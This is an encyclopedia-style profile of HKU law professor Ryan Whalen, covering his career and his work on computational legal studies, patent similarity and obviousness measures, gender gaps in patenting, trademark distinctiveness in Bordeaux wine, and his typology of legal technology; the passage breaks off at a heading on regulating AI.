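# Ryan Whalen: legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong

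## Training, university posts and field of research

Ryan Whalen is an associate professor in the Faculty of Law of the University of Hong Kong (HKU). He works mainly on intellectual property (patents, copyright and trademarks) and on innovation policy, or how governments encourage invention. He reads statutes and court decisions closely, as legal scholars traditionally have, but in much of his research he and his co-authors collect large numbers of legal documents and use computer programs to look for patterns that a reader working by hand would miss. Many scholars call this computational legal studies, and Whalen edited a book under that name in 2020.

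His publications include statistical studies of patents, wine brands and law professors, and an article on what makes a technology a legal technology. More recently he has written about copyright in works that people produce with generative AI. He wrote most of these papers with co-authors, often people from outside law.

### Education and posts

According to his HKU profile, *Professor Whalen, Ryan Seamus McGrath 王銳言*, Whalen took a BA in history at Saint Mary's University in Canada in 2008 and an MA in international communication studies at National Chengchi University in Taiwan in 2010. He then moved to Northwestern University in the United States, where he completed both a JD, the US professional law degree, and a PhD in Media, Technology and Society in 2016. He was also editor-in-chief of the *Northwestern University Law Review* while there. HKU lists his working languages as English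 and Mandarin.

His next post was also outside a law school. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, described Whalen as a faculty member at Dalhousie University's School of Information Management. HKU Law (2017), the law faculty's research blog, announced that he had joined HKU from Dalhousie in July 2017, so he probably spent only a year or so at Dalhousie after his degrees. He joined HKU as an assistant professor to teach intellectual property and information technology, patent law, and administrative law.

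This first period in Hong Kong lasted at most a little over three years. Whalen was still at HKU in June 2018, when he spoke at a conference there, but by November 2020 he had moved to the National University of Singapore (NUS). *Computational Legal Studies* (2020), an NUS Law news item about his book, describes him as an assistant professor in that faculty. Dalhousie University's *Ryan Whalen* lists him as an adjunct with a Singapore address, so he kept a tie to his old department in Canada. HKU Law (2022) welcomed him back in February 2022 as a tenured associate professor.

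Whalen was also a visiting scholar at the University of Chicago and the University of Glasgow. HKU's biographies give no years for either visit, but both took place before he returned to Hong Kong. The Chicago visit was probably during his first period at HKU, because his profile at Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre, lists the courses he was teaching in Hong Kong from 2017 and leaves out the journals that HKU later added to his biography.

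On the Dalhousie page, Whalen described his subject while hardly mentioning law. He wanted to measure how people use existing information to produce new knowledge. Patents suit that question well because each one is a public text that describes something its inventor presents as new and cites earlier work. A large collection of patents is therefore also a record of which earlier work inventors built on.

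### Roles at HKU, fellowships and conferences

Whalen directs the Centre for Interdisciplinary Legal Studies, according to HKU Law's *Prof. Ryan Whalen*. The centre runs conferences and workshops for people who combine law with other disciplines. It is also preparing an online encyclopaedia called *Law &*, edited by Whalen, in which each entry is to give one expert's view of a topic. In late 2026 the centre still listed the encyclopaedia as coming soon.

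Whalen also holds smaller positions at the university. HKU's *Professor Ryan Whalen* lists him as a member of the steering committee for data science and as a member of the Faculty of Science "by courtesy", a secondary affiliation alongside his post in law. His profile at the university's Law and Technology Centre, HKU's *Ryan Whalen*, lists three research areas: AI ethics and governance, computational law and legal informatics, and intellectual property and innovation law. It gives no position at the centre, so he seems to be an affiliate rather than one of the people who run it.

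University of Milan's *Ryan Whalen* lists him as a fellow from 2023 to 2025. In 2024 Microsoft Research named Whalen an AI & Society Fellow in a programme that brings scholars from outside computer science into projects with Microsoft's researchers. HKU Law (2026) gives his topic as copyright protection for user data in the era of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. His published work turned towards generative AI around the same time as the Microsoft fellowship.

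In May 2025 HKU hosted a two-day conference on AI regulation, which brought together lawyers, economists and computer scientists. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Legal Studies advertised the conference, but Whalen was not one of its organisers. *The Law, Technology and Economics of AI*, from the centre, lists the organisers as Adrian Kuenzler of HKU, Thibault Schrepel of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and Volker Stocker of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin.

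### Computational legal studies

The name "Computational Legal Studies" predates Whalen's use of it. Daniel Martin Katz, an American law professor, and Mike Bommarito started a blog by that name (2018) almost ten years before Whalen's conference. When Katz came to Hong Kong for the conference in June 2018, he wrote that a global gathering on the subject had seemed impossible when he and Bommarito began.

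Whalen was the contact for the event and received the paper proposals. In the HKU Law and Technology Centre's *Call-for-papers*, the organisers complained that scholars of "law and technology" mostly wrote about either the legal questions that new technologies raise or the effect of software on legal practice, and that few had studied how computers were changing legal research itself. They therefore invited three kinds of work, under a definition they called expansive: research that uses computational methods to answer questions of interest to legal scholars, work that develops or tests such methods, and work on computational legal studies as a sub-discipline. They accepted any computational method, including simulation and automated data collection.

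Whalen defines the neighbouring field of quantitative comparative law just as broadly. In a 2023 encyclopedia entry, which HKU Law's *Ryan Whalen on Quantitative Methods in Comparative Law (New Book Chapter)* (2024) reproduces in part, he includes any research that collects and analyses quantitative data to compare legal systems. Definitions like these identify a set of tools without settling what law is or which questions about it matter most, so scholars can accept them whatever their views on either.

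Elena Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, a professor in Rotterdam, defined the field more narrowly than Whalen. In *Computational Methods for Legal Analysis* (2021), an editorial for a law journal, she cited Whalen's definition when she described the field as the application of computing to law as a subject matter, but she put legal text at its centre. She placed the field between doctrinal scholarship, in which lawyers read legal documents and argue about what the rules are or should be, and empirical legal studies, in which researchers use statistics and experiments to learn how law works in practice. In her view, computational researchers apply empirical methods to the texts that doctrinal scholars study. Whalen's definition also covers research with no legal text in it, such as a computer simulation of how people respond to a rule.

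### The 2020 volume

The conference led to a book, *Computational Legal Studies: The Promise and Challenge of Data-Driven Research*, which Edward Elgar published in 2020. Whalen edited it and wrote the introduction. Fourteen of its fifteen chapters have at least one author who is listed as a speaker in HKU Law and Technology Centre's *The Emergence of Computational Legal Studies Conference 2018*. According to Edward Elgar Publishing's *Computational Legal Studies*, the topics range from the authorship of arbitration awards to how online platforms moderate users' posts. One chapter covers the state of the field in China, and another describes a German class in which law and computer science students analysed court decisions together.

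Several chapters deal with comparing texts. The basic tool is text similarity, a measure of how alike two documents are, computed from their words. Wolfgang Alschner's chapter is about automating such comparisons. Malcolm Langford, Daniel Behn and Runar Lie took up the related problem of predicting who wrote an investment treaty award from its style. (Such awards settle disputes between foreign investors and states.) Kantorowicz-Reznichenko described a high-stakes case of this kind. For its appeal in the Dutch courts against an arbitration award in the *Yukos* dispute, Russia paid for an expert report that compared the award's sentence structure with earlier writings by the arbitrators and the tribunal's assistant. The report attributed substantial parts of the award to the assistant, though Russia's payment for the analysis is a reason for some caution about it.

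Other contributors used citation networks, in which each judgment is a point linked to the judgments it cites. Researchers count or map the links to see which judgments later ones rely on. Henrik Palmer Olsen and Magnus Esmark used this method to look for the cases that the European Court of Human Rights cites for general principles of law. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko reported a study by Derlén and Lindholm of every judgment of the European Union's Court of Justice. It found that the cases lawyers usually think most important were not the ones that later judgments cited and applied most often. Whether the lawyers were wrong depends on how one defines importance, since a famous judgment may have settled its point so thoroughly that nobody needs to cite it any more.

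Whalen had written about this method well before the book. *Legal Networks* (Whalen, 2016) reviewed research that treated law as a network, suggested where it might go next, and set out caveats for scholars who wanted to take it up.

Alex Schwartz's chapter covers agent-based modelling, which doesn't require documents. The researcher writes a program with many simulated individuals, gives each one simple rules of behaviour, and runs it to see what they do in aggregate. A legal scholar might change one rule, such as the size of a fine, and run the program again. The results are only as accurate as the program's assumptions about how people behave.

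### Doubts about the methods

Some contributors wrote about the challenges mentioned in the book's subtitle. Charlotte Alexander and Mohammad Javad Feizollahi, for example, wrote about the difficulty of getting court data. Researchers who can obtain the records of only some courts, or only the decisions that judges chose to publish, may describe that sample very accurately and still be wrong about the legal system as a whole, however much computing power they have.

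Paul Gowder raises a more fundamental doubt. In his chapter, he asks whether legal thinking is computational at all, and when a machine might replace "Judge Hercules", the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imagined ideal judge, who has unlimited learning and patience. Much computational research can go ahead without an answer, because counting citations or comparing texts does not require a theory of how judges reason. The question becomes pressing when somebody proposes to let a program decide cases, or treats a successful forecast of a judgment as an explanation of it.

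Kantorowicz-Reznichenko's own warning concerned forecasting. To build a predictive model, researchers randomly split past decisions into two parts. They use one part to train the program, which picks up whatever features go together with each outcome, and the other to check how often it predicts the outcome correctly. In a 2004 study she cited, a statistical model correctly predicted 75% of upcoming US Supreme Court decisions, compared with 59% for a group of 83 legal experts.

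A model can predict outcomes correctly without identifying their causes. When another team trained a model on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, one of the features that predicted a finding against the state was the date October 2007. The date happened to coincide with that result in the data, and the program could not distinguish such a coincidence from a reason for the judges' decision. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko advised researchers to use these tools only for questions that prediction or classification can answer, but noted that methods for drawing causal conclusions with machine learning were gaining ground. The same caution applies to any study that finds a correlation, including Whalen's.

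A more practical obstacle is that few lawyers can use the methods. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko thought this a waste, because lawyers are best placed to understand legal texts and to see which questions are worth asking of them. Whalen has tried to address this in his teaching. In May 2026 HKU Law announced a five-day course for the end of August, with Whalen and his colleague John Zhuang Liu, who co-wrote the book's chapter on China, as lecturers. They designed it for doctoral students and early-career researchers who had never written code. The programme covered collecting and cleaning legal data, simple text analysis, charts, research ethics and reproducibility, which means setting out data and methods so that others can repeat the work. The organisers put understanding and research design ahead of technical mastery, and they wanted participants to learn to judge the limits of the methods as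 well as to begin using them.

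## Statistical studies of patents, brands and legal scholars

Most of Whalen's statistical work starts by measuring how far apart two inventions, two fields of technology or two brand names are. He and his co-authors then check whether that distance correlates with something lawyers care about, such as an examiner's decision or the price of a bottle of wine. Nearly all of these studies use existing records rather than experiments, so most of their findings are associations.

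### Turning patents into numbers

To compare two texts by computer, a researcher first turns each one into a list of numbers, called a vector. In the simplest version, each number is how many times a particular word appears. Suppose the whole vocabulary is "shoe", "yarn" and "valve". A patent that uses "shoe" twice and "yarn" once, but not "valve", becomes (2, 1, 0). A second patent that uses "shoe" once and "yarn" twice becomes (1, 2, 0), and a third that uses only "valve", three times, becomes (0, 0, 3).

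A common way to compare two such lists is cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₃B₃) / (√(A₁² + A₂² + A₃²) × √(B₁² + B₂² + B₃²))

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results. For the first two patents, that gives 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, both √5 here, so the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. The first and third patents share no words and score 0. Dividing by length keeps long documents from looking similar to everything. For example, a patent with the counts (4, 2, 0) is twice as long as the first one but scores 1 against it, because it uses the same words in the same proportions.

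Plain word counts treat "car" and "automobile" as two unrelated words. To avoid this, *Patent Similarity Data and Innovation Metrics* (Whalen, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2020) uses Doc2Vec, a neural network that learns by predicting words from their context and from the document they appear in. After training, it gives every document a list of 300 numbers, and documents that use related words in related ways get similar lists. The formula is the same as in the example, but each list has 300 numbers instead of three.

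The team applied this method to the text of US utility patents (those for inventions rather than designs or plants) granted from 1976 through 2019. They published about 640 million similarity scores, along with the code. The scores cover every pair in which one patent cites the other, as well as each patent paired with the 100 patents most similar to it.

As one would expect, random pairs were the least alike on average, and pairs from the same technical category were more alike the narrower the category. Patents that cite each other had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.09 for pairs with no citation between them. But scores varied a lot even within a narrow category, and the team advised care in interpreting any single score.

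The data also showed that patents that ended up in court tended to have a much closer nearest neighbour than other patents did. Crowding may cause lawsuits because owners of similar patents come into conflict, but a valuable technology could also attract both rivals and lawsuits. Whalen and colleagues also found that patent examiners cite earlier patents that are more similar to the application than the ones applicants cite. Examiners may be better at searching, or applicants may prefer to leave out earlier patents that could hurt their applications. The researchers did not choose between these two explanations.

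Their most striking finding was that patents had become less and less similar to the earlier work they cite. Part of the reason may be that technology as a whole has become more varied, since random pairs of patents from the same year also became less similar, though that change was fairly small. Filippi-Mazzola, Bianchi and Wit (2022), in *Drivers of the decrease of patent similarities from 1976 to 2021*, confirmed the fall with a different language model, run on the abstracts of about 7.5 million patents. But once they accounted for other changes, including the number of documents applicants cite and the growing age of those documents, the underlying trend looked fundamentally different from the plain yearly average. The falling average is therefore weak evidence that inventors now draw on more distant knowledge.

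The choice of language model can also affect the measured trend. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics*, a study of that choice, reports that patents from the same period have grown less alike, which agrees with the results Whalen's team found for random pairs. It adds that a researcher who picks one model without testing it against others may find no clear trend, or the opposite one.

### Measuring whether an invention is obvious

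A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly, which leaves the public with higher prices and fewer competitors. This is worthwhile if the invention would otherwise have come much later or not at all. If any competent engineer would soon have made it anyway, the public gets nothing in return. Under US law, an invention therefore can't be patented if an imagined average worker in the field would have found it obvious at the time. Lawyers call this imagined worker the "person having ordinary skill in the art", or the ordinary artisan.

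Judges have struggled with this test for more than a century. One reason is hindsight: once somebody has explained an invention, most people find it hard to believe that it was ever difficult. Another is that courts mix two ideas of what the test is for. Under one of them, the law should reward creativity. Under the other, it should reward only inventions that needed the promise of a patent. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, in *A Network Theory of Patentability* (2020), largely accept the second idea and look for a way to measure it. (Laura Pedraza-Fariña is a law professor at Northwestern.)

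They start from research on innovation that treats inventing as searching for existing knowledge and combining it. Some inventors draw on closely related knowledge, as when a phone maker fits a better screen. Others combine fields that have had little to do with each other, as the first "smart" thermostat did with machine learning and home thermostats. Distant combinations tend to cost more and fail more often, because people from different fields have to find each other and learn each other's methods, but the successes tend to matter more. The two authors conclude that patents should mainly encourage distant combinations.

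Their measure uses the patent office's technical categories rather than the words of the patents. From all US patents since 1836, they calculated how often a patent in one category also belongs to another. For example, the categories of a Google-owned patent on a smart thermostat include air conditioning, control systems and the transmission of digital information, which make three pairs. Each pair has two probabilities, because the share of air-conditioning patents that also involve digital transmission differs from the share of digital-transmission patents that also involve air conditioning.

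| Pair of categories | Chance that a patent in the first is also in the second | Chance that a patent in the second is also in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning, control systems | 0.03690 | 0.03312 |
| Air conditioning, digital transmission | 0.01116 | 0.00028 |
| Control systems, digital transmission | 0.00666 | 0.00019 |

For each pair they keep the higher probability, then take the lowest of the remaining three. The thermostat's score is 0.00666, meaning that fewer than seven in a thousand control-system patents also involved digital transmission. A low score means the combination is rare, so the invention is less likely to be obvious. They then compare the score with those of other patents in the same main category, because some fields routinely combine more widely than others. The thermostat scored about half a standard deviation below its field's average, so it was unusual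 but not extreme.

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen tested the score against past decisions. Examiners made 21% fewer obviousness rejections than chance would predict among the tenth of applications with the rarest combinations, and 9% more among the tenth with the most common. They also looked at patents that had reached the Federal Circuit, the US court that hears patent appeals. The court had held all ten of the highest-scoring patents obvious and seven of the ten lowest-scoring ones nonobvious. These are associations, and the one for examiners is modest. The court results look stronger but come from twenty patents at the two extremes.

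This test is odd because the authors distrust the decisions they use as a benchmark. They answer that a good legal theory should generally fit past decisions but still be able to show that some were wrong. They think one such mistake was a ruling against Nike, which wanted to patent a knitted upper for a shoe. The patent office's appeal board held that the idea was obvious in light of earlier documents on footwear and knitting. But patents had very rarely combined one of the footwear categories with knitting (the probability was 0.0002), and the two older documents about knitted helmets dated from 1939. The authors ask why nobody had made the combination in all that time if it was so obvious. One possible reply is that nobody had wanted it. The score is the same whether two fields stay apart because joining them is hard or because there is little to gain.

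The reverse problem arises with drugs. Chemists may spend years testing compounds by well-known methods within a single field. The authors would call this a local search, so the score may make the result look obvious, although it was expensive and uncertain and may well have needed a patent. They accept that local research sometimes needs this protection, so they would use the score to sort inventions into local and distant ones and have examiners and judges ask different questions about each group. This answers much of the objection but leaves much of the old, vague test in place.

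Somebody also has to decide how rare a combination must be, which the authors call a policy decision that theory can guide but not settle. They also acknowledge how much the design of the formula affects the outcome. If they had kept the lower probability in each pair, the thermostat's raw score would have been 0.00019, about 35 times smaller. Whalen's work on text similarity points to a further weakness. In the dataset paper of the same year, he and his colleagues complained that studies based on categories treat all patents within a category as identical. A score based on the patents' text might do better, though a lawyer would find it harder to check than a count of categories.

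The two authors later studied the imagined average worker directly in *The Ghost in the Patent System* (2022), which HKU lists as an empirical study of patent law's "elusive" ordinary artisan. The earlier article had explained that what counts as obvious depends on the worker's field and what people in that field knew at the time, and that the law has no good method for determining either.

### Patent thickets

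Text similarity can also help find patent thickets, which are dense sets of overlapping patents around one product or technology. Earlier researchers had looked for thickets in citations, for example by checking which firms' patents seemed to block one another. In *Semantically-Based Patent Thicket Identification* (2020), Whalen and four co-authors, led by Mateusz Gątkowski, used the content of the patents instead. Their method detects thickets but does not measure the harm they do.

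Whalen discussed the harm from extra drug patents in a 2024 *New England Journal of Medicine* article with Bernard Chao, Aaron Kesselheim and Sean Tu. In the opening, which HKU Law reproduces, they explain that a company that wants to sell a cheaper version of a drug must deal with every patent covering the original. It can wait for a patent to expire, design its product to avoid it, or ask a court to invalidate it. Each extra patent therefore adds delay or expense, even if it covers only a small variation, and the original manufacturer can keep charging high prices in the meantime. This argument is based on how the rules work and does not depend on a statistical estimate.

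### Women inventors and unconventional inventions

According to the University of Washington (2025), only 13% of US patents in 2019 named women inventors, partly because women's applications are less likely to be approved. In *The institutional dynamics of inequality for women inventors who break with conventional thinking*, Sowrirajan, Whalen and Uzzi (2026) asked whether women face this disadvantage with every kind of invention. They used data on millions of US patent applications and separated inventions that combine knowledge in familiar ways from those that combine it in surprising ways.

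They found no gap between men and women for highly conventional inventions. The gap appeared when women tried to patent unconventional ones, which is worrying because the researchers think these inventions drive science forward.

They attribute this to examiners' experience and to how the patent office assigns applications. Examiners need experience to judge an unusual combination, and Whalen had argued in 2018 that inventions spanning several fields are hard for an office whose examiners specialise. Women examiners have, on average, less of this experience than men, and the office disproportionately assigns women's applications to them. A woman with an unconventional invention is therefore more likely to get an inexperienced examiner, who is more likely to turn it down.

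The authors' main evidence against prejudice as a simple explanation is that male examiners granted more of women's unconventional applications than female examiners did. *High-Impact Innovations and Hidden Gender Disparities in Inventor-Evaluator Networks* (2024) reported that women examiners rejected up to 33 percent more of these applications than men did. That figure is the top of a range, so the typical difference was probably smaller. The 2024 paper is almost certainly the preprint of the 2026 article, since it has the same three authors and a closely matching abstract. In 2024 the authors wrote that there was no gap for conventional innovations, but in 2026 they limited this claim to highly conventional ones.

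The comparison between examiners counts against the idea that men at the patent office are holding women back, but it is weaker evidence against bias in general, because men and women can share the same doubts about a woman's unusual idea. Sowrirajan and colleagues are fairly careful about this and present the institutional explanation as a complement to explanations based on bias.

A bigger limit is that the patent office did not assign the applications at random, but used each one's technical category to decide which group of examiners would handle it. If women inventors and women examiners tend to work in the same fields, women examiners will handle more of the women's applications, and unconventional patents may be harder to get in those fields for other reasons. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the field or the year, but not for what the records leave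 out, which might include how well a lawyer drafted the application. The study therefore supports an association and a plausible account of its cause, but does not prove that examiners' inexperience produces the gap.

*Closing the Gender Gap in Patenting* gives firmer evidence on a related question, using a randomised trial in which the same office gave extra help to some applicants who had no lawyer. Both men and women benefited, but the gain in the probability of getting a patent was over 12 percentage points larger for women. Much of this came from successful negotiations in which the examiner amended the application. The University of Washington reported a 17% increase for women applying for the first time.

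Because the trial assigned help at random, it supports the causal claim that a change in office practice can narrow the gap, at least among people without lawyers. This fits the general argument of Whalen and his co-authors, but their specific explanation still needs testing because the trial did not vary the examiners' experience. The patent office could test it by randomly assigning similar applications to examiners with more and less experience.

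### Distinctive names and the price of wine

Trademark law protects names that set one producer's goods apart from another's. Lawyers and marketing scholars have long assumed that a distinctive name is worth money, with little evidence to go on. Whalen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur looked for some in Bordeaux, where they had already studied how crowded the brand names are in a 2021 paper called *How Many Latours Is Too Many?*

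For their 2025 study, they collected the prices and professional ratings of thousands of Bordeaux wines and measured how much each brand differed from the others. In the abstract on the HKU Law blog, they report that wines with more distinctive names sold for higher prices. This was true of both lower-quality and higher-quality wines. The premium was larger in dollars for the better wines, though not necessarily as a share of the price.

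The ratings let the authors compare wines that critics judged to be about equally good. This makes the link between names and prices more convincing, because otherwise it might only mean that good producers choose unusual names. The link is still an association, since a producer that takes trouble over its name may also spend more on advertising or have better distributors, and critics' scores don't measure either. Imitation could distort the result in the other direction. If lesser producers borrow part of a famous estate's name, that name becomes less distinctive while the estate's wine stays expensive, so the true value of a distinctive name would be higher than the data suggest.

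To show cause, the researchers would need something closer to an experiment, such as data on producers that changed their names but not their wine. Even then, the result might not apply to goods like washing powder, which buyers can judge more easily. Bordeaux has many producers of one kind of product, which makes it a good place to look for the effect but may also make it an unusual market.

### Law professors with degrees in other subjects

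With Abeer Sharma and Shuting Zhang, Whalen also used these methods to compare law professors who had a degree outside law with those who had only law degrees, at 50 of the world's leading law schools. Those with a degree outside law tended to have significantly greater academic impact, according to the 2025 abstract on the HKU Law blog. The researchers took this as support for interdisciplinary approaches in hiring, teaching and research.

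The result is an association, and it gives only limited support for a change in policy because nobody assigned professors to study economics or sociology. People who take a second subject may already be more ambitious, or they may have spent longer learning to do research. They may also write for readers in other disciplines, where more people can cite them, which would give their work greater measured impact without making it better legal scholarship. All the professors in the study already had jobs at leading schools, so the comparison leaves out everyone who took a second degree and never got such a post. A law school might gain from hiring more people with outside degrees, but the study doesn't show how much.

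## A conceptual analysis of legal technology and automated decisions

In April 2022, shortly after he returned to Hong Kong, Whalen published *Defining legal technology and its implications*, a conceptual article he wrote alone. It deals with a disagreement about what technology will do to the law. Some writers expect it to make legal work more efficient and justice accessible to more people. Others fear that it will worsen existing biases or harm justice in other ways. Whalen thinks the two views are compatible, because "legal tech" covers very different things and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

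Writers usually sort legal technologies by area of law, such as financial regulation or contracts, or discuss one kind at a time, such as search engines or chatbots. Neither approach helps much in comparing technologies across the field. Paul Gowder, who later wrote a chapter for Whalen's book, had suggested grouping them by effect, separating those that do lawyers' existing work more cheaply from those that automate legal decisions in ways that were impossible before. Whalen found this useful but also wanted a definition.

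### What counts as legal technology

Whalen defines legal technology as any device that people can use to interact with the substance of law, or that helps them do so, along with the skills and techniques for using it. The substance of law is the rules, norms and principles themselves. People interact with it when they make law, find out what it is, enforce it or comply with it. Whalen includes techniques so that a machine learning model counts as a technology, as well as the computer that runs it.

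This is much wider than the usual meaning, since it includes writing and papermaking, whereas most scholars limit the term to digital tools. It also depends on what a device can do, regardless of what its makers intended. Practitioners often disagree. In Artificial Lawyer's *How Do You Define ‘Legal Tech’?* (2021), a contributor from the law firm Linklaters denied that Microsoft Word is legal tech, because its developers did not design it for lawyers. Whalen counts his own word processor as legal tech, though only as a generic tool.

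Whalen's definition of legal technology excludes the bicycle that a lawyer rides to work but includes a car's speedometer, because it helps the driver obey the speed limit. By the same reasoning, a restaurant's fridge thermometer would count wherever there are food safety rules. So many ordinary objects qualify that the definition is of little use without the categories Whalen builds on it.

Some later authors have adopted the definition. Nhemi, in *Law Without Lawyers*, draws on it to describe legal tech as technology that enables people to achieve legal ends, then divides the field into tools for consumers and tools for lawyers. Nhemi writes about consumer services in Africa, where many people can't afford a lawyer. Whalen's categories leave out this division, which matters because a wrong answer is more dangerous when no lawyer will check it. Others define the term more narrowly. *Towards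 A Structured Overview of Use Cases for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a review of software that processes legal text, uses it for innovative technology that improves legal services. There seems to be no published argument against Whalen's definition.

### Affordances, directness and specificity

Whalen borrows the idea of an affordance from psychology to describe what a technology can do. An affordance is a use that a technology makes possible, whether or not anyone uses it that way. For example, people can read a paperback for its story, hold down papers with it or swat a fly with it. Someone who can't read its language can still use it as a paperweight.

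He uses the idea to criticise forecasts that predict the future of the legal profession solely from what a machine can do. People choose which uses of a technology to adopt, and the law can prohibit some of them. For example, speed cameras can enforce the speed limit only where the law permits them.

Whalen then places technologies on two scales. Specificity is the degree to which a technology's possible uses are legal. A word processor scores low, and a program that generates contract clauses scores high. Directness is the degree to which a technology engages with the law officially and without a human intermediary.

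Whalen explains directness with speed limits. A speedometer is very indirect, because the driver has to know the limit, compare it with the reading and slow down. A police officer's radar gun also needs an operator, but it is more direct because the authorities calibrate it and accept its readings. A speed camera detects the offence and issues the ticket by itself.

Whalen also imagines a system that monitors congestion and changes the speed limit to suit the traffic. Unlike the camera, which applies a rule that people made, this system changes the rule, so in a sense it makes law. In 2022 he called such technology largely theoretical but thought it had especially powerful implications.

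The two scales give four types:

| Type | Are its uses mainly legal? | Does it engage directly with the law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic technology | No | No, or hardly at all | Power plant |
| Generic legal technology | No | It varies | Self-driving car |
| Shallow legal technology | Yes | Very little | Case-law search engine |
| Deep legal technology | Yes | Yes | Tax software |

A self-driving car is for transport, but it also contains traffic rules and checks whether it is complying with them. A case-law search engine is for legal work, but lawyers still have to decide what the cases mean. Tax software applies tax rules to a person's income and marital status to calculate what they owe. It would engage with the law even more directly if a tax authority made the result binding.

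The scales are not independent, as Whalen notes in the caption to his diagram. Technologies that apply legal rules usually have mainly legal uses, so high directness tends to bring high specificity. The reverse is not true. For example, a law firm's system for storing and reusing old contract clauses is highly specific but not very direct.

He also admits that generic technology should fill only a small corner of the diagram, because anything that can interact with the law at all counts as generic legal technology. That category therefore includes both highlighters and self-driving cars, although a highlighter does nothing without a reader. A technology's place in the category reveals little about how direct it is, so the two scales are more informative than the four types.

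Directness also combines two features, official standing and automation, that don't always occur together. A radar gun has official standing but needs an operator, while a self-driving car makes its own decisions but has no official standing. Whalen gives no rule for which is more direct. Official standing probably matters more to someone worried about unfair punishment, and automation to someone worried about lawyers' jobs.

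### Three kinds of effect

Whalen calls an effect "legal" when a technology changes the rules themselves, as the traffic-controlled speed limit would. He also imagines a tool that could measure exactly how innovative an invention is. Patent offices could then protect more innovative inventions for longer, whereas nearly all patents now last for the same time. (He cites his own network score for patents here.)

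Functional effects change how people practise, use or access the law while the rules stay the same. For example, a court with a better case-management system can hear more cases a day. Some functional effects are harder to foresee. Tax software makes complicated rules easier to follow, which also lets legislators write rules too complicated to apply by hand.

General effects reach beyond the legal system. Written laws applied more consistently and over a wider area than spoken ones, which Whalen thinks encouraged commerce. Self-driving cars could affect where people choose to live and how governments pay for public transport.

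Any legal technology can have any of these effects, but Whalen expects certain patterns. More direct technologies are more likely to have legal effects, and so to raise questions of fairness and due process. More specific ones are more likely to have functional effects, which matter most for access to justice and for lawyers' professional ethics. More generic technologies are more likely to have general effects, which are hard to predict while a technology is new.

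He suggests that general regulation may suit generic tools, while professional bodies or the courts may be better placed to regulate specialised ones. A 2015 US appeals court decision, *Lola v Skadden*, could make it difficult for professional bodies to do this, especially for the tools that automate the most. As Nhemi describes it, the court held that tasks a machine can do entirely by itself are not the practice of law, so they fall outside the profession's rules.

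Whalen supports these patterns with examples but did not test them. The pattern for specific technologies is close to true by definition, since a tool for legal work will change that work if people use it. It is harder to tell whether the change helps anyone. He accepts that such tools could make legal help cheaper, or widen inequality if only richer people can afford them. There is still little evidence either way. *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology* (2026), a survey of research on tools for improving access to justice, found that rigorous evaluation was scarce and that most studies did not establish whether the tools worked for the people they were meant to help.

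### Which decisions to automate

Whalen's view of automating a rule depends on whether people agree on its purpose. Traffic rules exist to get people to their destinations safely and quickly. Engineers can measure safety and speed, so he sees little reason to object to a machine applying or even adjusting such rules.

He is much more cautious where the law raises moral questions, as criminal law does. There, he writes, technology must not deprive people of their "right to a human decision", a phrase he takes from the law professor Aziz Huq. If courts or officials use machines for these decisions at all, he wants the machines used alongside human decision-makers at first.

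Whalen's main example is an imaginary program that sorts speech into what the constitution protects and what the state may restrict, then acts on the result, perhaps by ordering someone to take a post down. He doubts that such a program could be accurate without a huge amount of context, but supposes for the sake of argument that it could apply today's categories correctly. One category is "fighting words", which US law defines as words that injure by being spoken or are likely to provoke immediate violence.

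He would still object to the program. It would involve no people who could recognise a new exception or reinterpret an old one, and it would miss changes in what words mean. Its designers would also have no agreed standard to follow, because reasonable people disagree about what is threatening and how far the law should restrict it.

The worry about a program stuck in the past is only partly convincing, because its developers could retrain it and it could pass unusual cases to a judge. The lack of an agreed target is a more serious problem. Somebody would have to choose whose judgments the program should copy, and better software would not make that choice less controversial.

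Traffic also raises more moral questions than Whalen suggests. A lower speed limit may save lives but makes everyone's trips longer, and an engineer cannot measure how much delay a life is worth. Patents raise a similar problem, since Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen themselves describe the cut-off for their score as a policy decision. Still, a government can settle such questions openly and then have a machine apply the answers. Disagreement about speech keeps recurring from case to case, so Whalen's distinction holds up fairly well as a matter of degree.

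But neither of his scales measures this moral element. A speed camera and a program that sentenced criminals would be close together on his diagram, since both would be official, automatic and used mainly for legal purposes. Whalen would accept the camera but object to the sentencing program, so anyone who uses the diagram also has to consider the area of law.

He also leaves open how long the period of joint decisions should last. If people have a right to a human decision, it is not obvious why a machine's good record should end that right.

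### Language models

Whalen's article came out nearly eight months before ChatGPT and does not classify general-purpose language models, so placing them in his scheme goes beyond what he discussed. A chatbot that can write poems, computer code and tenancy agreements has low specificity. If a tenant uses it to draft a letter to a landlord, a person still mediates between the program and the law, which makes the chatbot generic legal technology at the indirect end.

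A model's category can change when somebody builds a product on it. COHUBICOL's *Casetext’s CoCounsel through the lens of the Typology* notes that Casetext, the legal technology company whose products include CoCounsel, announced a collaboration with OpenAI. A research assistant for lawyers would be shallow legal technology, a category that Whalen says consists largely of generic tools adapted for legal use. If a welfare office let a model decide claims, the system would be deep legal technology with official power. The scheme therefore works better for particular products and uses than for the models underneath them.

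Language models also expose a tension in the article. Whalen says that generic technologies need careful forethought because their effects can spread widely, but he concludes that they are less likely to raise regulatory concerns when people adopt them for legal purposes. These claims are consistent if he means only concerns specific to law, such as due process. That reading works for highlighters but is less reassuring for language models, because many courts and agencies could use the same model for their decisions, and one flaw in it might affect them all.

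COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, instead sorts technologies by whether they might affect "legal effect", as when a judgment or a contract changes what someone is entitled or obliged to do. According to COHUBICOL's *FAQs & methodology*, its researchers consider who might use a system, where and for what purpose, including uses that the provider did not intend. This approach suits language models better than Whalen's because it starts from how people use them. But it takes more work, and the project covered only 30 systems, whereas Whalen's scales can give a rough answer for almost any technology.

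### Regulating AI

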